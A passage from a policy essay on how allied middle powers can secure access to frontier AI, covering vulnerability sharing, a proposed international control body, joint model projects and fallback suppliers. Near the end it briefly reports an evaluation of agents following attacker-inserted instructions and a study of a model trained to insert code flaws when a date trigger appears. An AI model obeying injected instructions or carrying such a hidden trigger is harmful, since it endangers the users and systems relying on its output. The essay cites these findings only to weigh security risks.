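| Reviewer | Three experts with security clearance from different member states, none from an agency that could use the secret | An agency that wants to keep a flaw should not judge its own request |

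Under the rule, the NSA could still have kept the attack on encryption secret in December and published general advice. But the time limit for sharing would have started once an AI company told the agency about its discovery. Germany and Japan would have heard when Britain did, unless the NSA asked for a delay. In that case, three outsiders would have known how long the agency had waited and why.

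Intelligence agencies would object to the whole scheme, especially the trigger. They would want an exception for flaws they find themselves and might refuse to join without one. That exception would leave out the flaw behind EternalBlue, which did more harm to British hospitals than most flaws companies find. But a duty that covered only companies would still be worth having, especially as AI developers may soon find far more flaws than spies do. Allies could agree to that duty first and negotiate over the agencies later.

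Some of the institutions and laws that sharing would need already exist or are under consideration. Britain's government is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies in July to deal with software flaws. Its tasks include checking that flaws are real and helping to distribute repairs for widely used products, according to Mondaq. A clearinghouse like this will know about many flaws before foreign defenders do, so it would be a natural place to apply the 30-day deadline.

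Courts can fine a company that withholds information, but no court is likely to punish the NSA for withholding it from Portugal. The reviewers' only real way to put pressure on a government would be to announce that it had exceeded its permitted delay, without revealing the secret. This might embarrass a government that cares what its allies think, but attackers would also learn that there was something to look for.

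More recipients also make leaks more likely, so the early notice should contain only what a defender needs, such as the product's name and a setting to switch off. Even that can help a skilled attacker, which is the best argument for telling the maker at least seven days before anyone else.

### An agreement open to everyone

On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a short statement called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands, which address different groups:

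1. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that can set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

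The 22 signatures included two from Finland and one from Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, so reports of 22 nations overstate the number. The other countries range from Germany, Canada and Australia to Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Not all of them are democracies, but Chatham House suggests that all the group's members are arguably middle powers.

The countries that did not sign the call are more prominent than those that did. They include the United States, China, Britain and France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) adds India, Japan and South Korea, and reports that Washington and Beijing have both rejected calls to slow AI development for the sake of safety. Most of the testing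 that the signatories want would take place inside companies over which they have little power.

The Call is not binding. As the Hindustan Times explains, it creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, so governments would have to negotiate all of that. The signatories want to avoid "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they ask for shared expertise and incident reports and don't say who should get a model. Kenya, for example, could gain the means to judge an American model's dangers without gaining the right to use it.

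Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is encouraging in one way, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined that agency at the height of the Cold War. But the agency was founded in 1957, three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech proposing it, and gained much stronger inspection powers only after 1970. Its inspectors can also weigh uranium. AI inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but a copy of a model's weights would be harder to find because it fits on a few disks and, unlike uranium, gives off no radiation.

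Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. This is a strong reason not to wait for a treaty but a weaker reason not to negotiate one, because prosecutors in Berlin or Brussels can't do much about a developer in Hangzhou that never does business in Europe.

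A universal agreement would be most useful for dangers that no coalition can keep outside its borders, such as runaway AI agents or an engineered disease. A UN institution could also keep a list of people to call in every country. It would be poorly suited to deciding who gets a dangerous model, because its members would include the states that others want to keep the model from.

### How the designs compare

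Allies could combine these designs, since a state can license chips, pay for safety and accept a duty to warn at the same time. The table shows the designs' different weaknesses, with scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The scores are rough judgments that assume members mostly follow the rules, the third design includes the duty to warn, and the United States and China stay outside the fourth, as they have so far.

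| Design | Preventing misuse | Reducing dependence | Preventing selective disclosure | Speed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered licensing | 3: keeps chips and weights from hostile states, but not from criminals in a trusted one | 1: one government writes the list and can withdraw it | 1: covers exports and leaves warnings to the holder's discretion | 5: the same government can add a letter to the list within hours |
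| Conditional benefit sharing | 4: members must regulate their own developers, though more of them hold the technology | 3: chips on a member's soil and money in escrow help, but the next model still comes from the giver | 2: the giver can treat warnings as one more reward | 2: members may argue for months about who broke the rules |
| Shared testing and warning | 3: testers can find a danger before release but can't stop the release | 2: members learn more, but testing closed models takes someone else's permission | 4: all members hear together, though intelligence agencies may win an exception | 4: a 24-hour deadline and existing secure channels, if officials use them |
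| Wider agreement | 1: the two countries that build most frontier models have accepted no duties | 2: spreads expertise but gives no right to any model | 2: calls for shared incident reports, with nobody to demand them | 1: an institution that nobody has founded can't act |

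## What can allies do that build no frontier model?

These designs can start only if the countries that have the models agree. An ally that builds no frontier model still has choices it can make on its own, and the best one depends partly on how AI develops.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think the two most important variables are how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap alternatives, a gap they call the frontier premium. A cut-off does a country little harm if a free model is almost as good as the best American one, but the country will give up a great deal to keep access if the free model is far worse.

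Together the variables produce four possible worlds. Winter-Levy and colleagues put Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the premium is large, and the names of the other three suggest where they belong:

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Developers have learned to block distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and China falls further behind. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that an ally look for a place in the AI supply chain, or some other tie, that would make the United States reluctant to cut it off.

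If the premium is large but progress is slow, an ally has more time to negotiate which of its agencies get which models, and the agreement stays useful for longer.

If the best model offers only a small advantage, using AI well matters more than having that model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, provided organisations build them into their daily work. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* similarly advises middle powers to compete at adapting AI to their governments and economies. Fast AI progress would give them less time to adapt it.

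The advantage of a frontier model over a published one depends on the task. Chinese companies publish most of their best models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. A model that far behind is good enough to help a hospital with its letters, but it may not be good enough to defend the hospital against an attacker with a better model.

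Anton Leicht expects more and more work to resemble the second case. Financial traders already spend heavily to gain microseconds, and he thinks AI could make such small advantages matter in many other industries. This is speculative, but if he is right, many countries will need better models than RUSI suggests.

The premium also affects what Washington wants. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* observes that a government can keep its best AI systems to itself if their value is mainly military, but if their value is mainly economic, it benefits from a lead only by letting companies, and ideally allies, use them.

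Since nobody knows which scenario will occur, Winter-Levy and colleagues look for policies that work in several. They consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. They also warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan, for example, would be worse off today if it had not invested in chips in the early 1980s.

### Bargaining for access

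Leicht thinks most middle powers should import frontier AI, because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to build it. He doesn't want them to rely on ordinary subscriptions, whose prices and terms a young company can change at will. He proposes "compute for access", in which a government signs a long-term agreement, built around data centres, with large developers. The agreement guarantees the state access to models and sets conditions for the contracts that private companies sign.

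Such an agreement has to deal with three risks:

- The supplier may raise its prices or sell the country a weaker version. The remedy is software that can switch to a competitor's model.
- The supplier may divert scarce computing power to its own training or to customers at home. Nobody can stockpile AI as they would oil, so the country needs computing power from several places, some of it domestic.
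- The supplier, or its government, may end access altogether. A country can prepare by running security-critical work in its own protected data centres and by keeping a weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback that it shares with its allies.

Leicht accepts that no country can remove the third risk, because running its whole economy on domestic models in case of an emergency would bankrupt it before any emergency came.

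The United States also needs a reason to sign and then to keep its word. Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept alliances steady, so allies should make themselves hard to do without. The research group Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, and that allies should make sure they get access in return. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the American window for shaping how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. If so, allies may get better terms now than later.

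Chipmaking equipment is probably the best thing any ally has to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a competitor would need many years to replace it. But the machines already in Taiwan would keep working for a while without new deliveries, so American developers might not notice a Dutch embargo for months, whereas foreign users lost Fable within hours in June. The threat of an embargo is therefore more useful in a long negotiation than in an emergency. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, because its machines contain American parts.

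Data-centre sites and electricity are easier to replace, since Norway, the Gulf states and many others offer them. A host gains some leverage once a data centre is built, because an American company won't want to abandon billions of dollars' worth of chips, but the host doesn't gain control of the models. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) points out that a government with legal authority over a company has authority over its model wherever the model runs.

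Europe also has industrial data that developers can't find on the internet. At a conference in May, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress called European datasets an advantage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026). A manufacturer's records of how its machines fail could be valuable for training, but the manufacturer can't take back a copy once it has shared one. It would keep more leverage by letting a developer train on the data inside the manufacturer's data centre, though the developer would still leave with some of the information in the trained model.

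### Does importing deepen the dependence?

Many Europeans want to import less. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist and a leader of the EuroStack campaign for European digital infrastructure, wants public money to go to European suppliers. From that point of view, a country that signs an agreement like Leicht's pays to make its dependence permanent.

Britain's experience gives this objection some support. Leicht considers the technology agreement between Britain and the United States the closest thing so far to the deals he wants, but notes it has stalled. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions from Britain on trade and regulation.

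Leicht answers that protecting local suppliers does harm too. A government that has paid for a national model is tempted to make its offices and companies use it, even if it is worse than the alternatives. He also thinks a mediocre national project is more dangerous than no project, because ministers who have spent several hundred million euros on it will want to wait another year before admitting that it isn't working. By then they may have lost the chance to negotiate.

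The two sides are partly talking about different products. European companies already sell usable cloud storage and office software, so buying from them can end a real dependence at a modest cost. No European company sells a model equal to Mythos, so a Dutch bank that refused to import it would be easier to attack today and might never gain independence in return.

The objection is still useful for deciding what an agreement should contain. A country that pays for a data centre should own the chips and be free to run other models on them, because otherwise it has mostly contributed land and electricity.

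Allies could also bargain for access as a group. The United States can pressure the Netherlands alone more easily than the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes trying this before spending $500 billion on a joint model. If the coalition gets reliable access, its members save the money. If it falls apart, they have learned without spending the $500 billion that they probably couldn't have built a model together either.

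### Building a model together

The $500 billion estimate is Leicht's own. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he put the cost of a joint frontier effort by allied democracies at about that much over four years, according to his interviewer, Tom Reed. Spread evenly, that would be roughly 0.6% a year of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. In his essay on imports, however, Leicht expects such ambitions to fail. He also told 80,000 Hours that the best outcome would be for the whole alliance to combine its supply chains, with the United States and the middle powers each doing what they are good at, so a joint model seems to be his fallback.

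Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful in their Oxford blueprint. They argue that "AI bridge powers", countries with plenty of researchers and data but too little scale to build frontier models alone, can do so if they pool their resources. They don't list these countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a similar group led by the EU, with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as possible partners.

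Pooling money makes sense for training a model because the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use it. Ten countries that train one model together each pay about a tenth of what they would pay alone. The cost of running the model rises with use, so each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues project these hardware and training costs:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
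| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections in the blueprint look far lower than Leicht's estimate, but they cover one training run and one cluster, and a leading developer may need several of each in a year. The project would also have to pay its researchers and fund experiments that fail. The blueprint cautions that the projections are unreliable and mentions a much higher forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars for a cluster in 2028. OpenAI's Stargate project alone was announced at over $100 billion a year, and four years of spending at that rate would come close to Leicht's total.

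The members already have some computing power. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. If all five opened on time and each chip counted as one H100, they would add about 3% to the world total that Stanford HAI reported this year. Leicht complains that even the most ambitious such projects aim for the capacity the United States had a year earlier.

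Members could also share the cost of data. Most training text is public, but developers pay experts to write and check examples. Ten governments could pay for that work once and share the results. They could add their own datasets, and some of their companies might contribute more in return for better access.

The blueprint proposes competing through new methods and reliability rather than size. Hospitals, banks and power companies hesitate to use AI that they can't control or trust. Countries with strong courts and data protection might be well placed to sell them a dependable model, even one several months behind the best. Leicht is sceptical about the new methods, because finding them also takes a lot of computing power, and the large American developers have repeatedly found them first. Those developers also want hospitals and banks as customers. And a dependable but weaker model would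 do little for a cyber-defence agency whose attackers have a stronger one.

The project would also run on chips from American companies. Washington could delay it by holding up export licences, just as it can cut off hosted access. Even with their own model, the members would still have to bargain for chips, and ASML would remain part of their leverage.

### Who would control the weights?

Abecassis and colleagues leave this to the founders. They assume for illustration that the project would license its models, but also mention running them centrally for members or releasing them openly. They cite several earlier joint projects as precedents, including the physics laboratory CERN, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the aircraft maker Airbus, and each would suggest a different answer.

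CERN gives every member state one vote, and richer members pay more. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Intelsat, which began launching communications satellites in the 1960s, gave more votes to members that invested more. The American company Comsat began with a share of about 61% and managed the system. Airbus started as a partnership of European aircraft makers and sells to airlines around the world.

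| If the project copied | Who would decide? | Who would hold the weights? | What could outsiders get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member governments, with one vote each | The joint laboratory | All published results, including the weights unless the founders made an exception |
| Intelsat | Members, with votes in proportion to investment | The joint organisation, perhaps managed by its largest investor | Hosted access, for a fee |
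| Airbus | The company's owners | The company | Whatever it could sell at a profit and get a licence to export |

CERN's publication rule suits particle physics, where publishing results endangers almost nobody, but it would be reckless for a model that can hack into power stations. Intelsat is a better fit, because its members shared a satellite's capacity without each needing possession of the satellite. But the biggest investor can dominate such an arrangement, so an AI project without the United States might depend on Germany or Japan instead.

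Voting rules also matter less if one country houses the only data centre. If the weights were stored in France, a future French government that quarrelled with its partners could send police to take control of the building, even if the treaty forbade it. The members could guard complete copies in two or three countries so that no single host could shut the others out, but thieves would then have more places to steal the weights from.

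### Keeping more than one supplier

Many analysts reject complete independence. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that middle powers together can keep a meaningful choice between the two. An ally could rent the best American models, keep open-weight models on its own computers for ordinary work and emergencies, and support a domestic developer on a modest scale.

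This requires the country to keep spare chips that may sit idle, and its engineers to test important software with at least two models. Funding a domestic developer costs much more. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney expects the cost of training a frontier model to pass $1 billion by 2027. It also notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI without producing a model that performs as well as the leading American or Chinese ones. A government that pays for a domestic model should therefore judge it as a fallback, not as a rival to Mythos.

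Open models are cheaper, and many of the best are Chinese. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for a middle power than closed ones, but still a form of dependence. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from releasing new models. The quality of Chinese models also depends on the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models as it does now. If Washington stopped distillation and other leaks, the Chinese models its allies could fall back on would get worse too.

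The security objection is more serious. Running a Chinese model on local computers keeps users' data out of China, but it doesn't make the model safe. In a 2025 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their task. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but other countries' institutes can repeat the test because the weights are public.

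A developer could also train a model to misbehave only in certain conditions. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. There is no public proof that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger, but a buyer can't easily rule it out. A government could reasonably use a Chinese model to translate tourist leaflets, but not to write control software for a dam. Mistral's open models would avoid some of these worries, and a European government could more easily take a French company to court.

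A second supplier also helps allies negotiate. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a bloc such as India, France and Japan could threaten to move to open-weight models if the United States restricted access. American officials will believe the threat only if the bloc's software already works with those models.

### Australia after a cut-off

The United States could cut off foreign users again, this time while American customers keep their access. Australia, a close ally with no frontier model, already waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre. The centre lists critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets as areas where Australia is stronger.

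The centre presents these as things to invest in, and they would work poorly as leverage. Australia mines more lithium than any other country, but most of it goes to China for refining, so American companies would hardly notice an embargo at first. Withholding rare earths would hurt American manufacturers more, but it would also help China, which dominates the market. The United States would probably miss the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap most, but closing it would damage Australia's own defence, and no Australian government is likely to do that over access to a model.

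The time Australia would need to find a substitute depends on the use. These are rough estimates:

| What Australia would lose | Substitute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Help with letters, translation and customer service | An open model on Australian computers | Days if the software can already switch, otherwise months |
| The best tool for finding flaws in bank and power networks | Weaker open models, and repairs that others publish | About six months for open models to catch up with what it lost, if Chinese developers keep their pace and keep publishing |
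| A model for classified work | A copy in a secure Australian data centre | Almost none if the contract already allows it; perhaps two years if the building doesn't exist |
| Steady access to each new frontier model | A model of its own | Many years, if it ever succeeded |

The second row is the dangerous one because, for six months, attackers with a stolen or jailbroken copy could search Australian networks with a better tool than the defenders had.

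The United States Studies Centre advises Australia to argue for priority access for trusted allies, or for tiered access that gives security agencies and vetted defenders the strongest models. Independent experts, possibly with help from Australia's new AI Safety Institute, would examine claims about jailbreaks so that Washington would block a model only on evidence. Australia is better placed to make this case than to make a threat, because the United States benefits if Australian banks and bases are hard to hack.

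But it assumes that officials in Washington follow a rule. Dean Ball, who used to advise Trump on AI, expects an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Australia should therefore start with software that can switch between models, which is fairly cheap and useful in all four of Carnegie's worlds. Then it could negotiate for a copy of a model on Australian soil for classified work. It could also join an allied effort to build a model, as a junior partner offering land, power and minerals, but it couldn't count on having that model before the next cut-off.

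The Netherlands would need about as long to replace the models, but it could make a more credible threat because of ASML.

### Would a joint project share beyond its members?

Abecassis and colleagues argue in a note that a coalition would share more with outsiders than a single state would, because members with different strategic interests would find it harder to keep withholding everything. France might want to sell to Morocco, for example, and Japan to Vietnam.

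Yet they also promise members "privileged" access that would give their industries a competitive advantage, and suggest that this access could grow with each member's contribution. Every outsider who gets the model on the same terms reduces that advantage. A Korean carmaker whose taxes helped pay for the model may not want its Turkish competitor to have it.

When a group of countries decides whether to share AI, the voting rule could matter as much as the members' generosity. If ten members voted on giving Kenya hosted access, and each had an independent 20% chance of objecting, the proposal would pass only 11% of the time if one objection could block it (0.8^10). It would pass 97% of the time if six votes in favor were enough.

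Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States would object to a project that released the weights of a model four months behind the American frontier. It would object because every terrorist and hostile state could use a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and because American companies would have only four months to sell a model before a free one undercut it. Washington could respond by refusing to license the project's chips.

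Hosted access with safeguards would avoid most of this, and members could publish discoveries and warnings without sharing the model at all. Members would find it easiest to promise both in the founding treaty, before they had a successful model and companies lobbying against sharing it. A Kenyan hospital could then rely on a treaty right, and members would have to amend the treaty to shut the hospital out.
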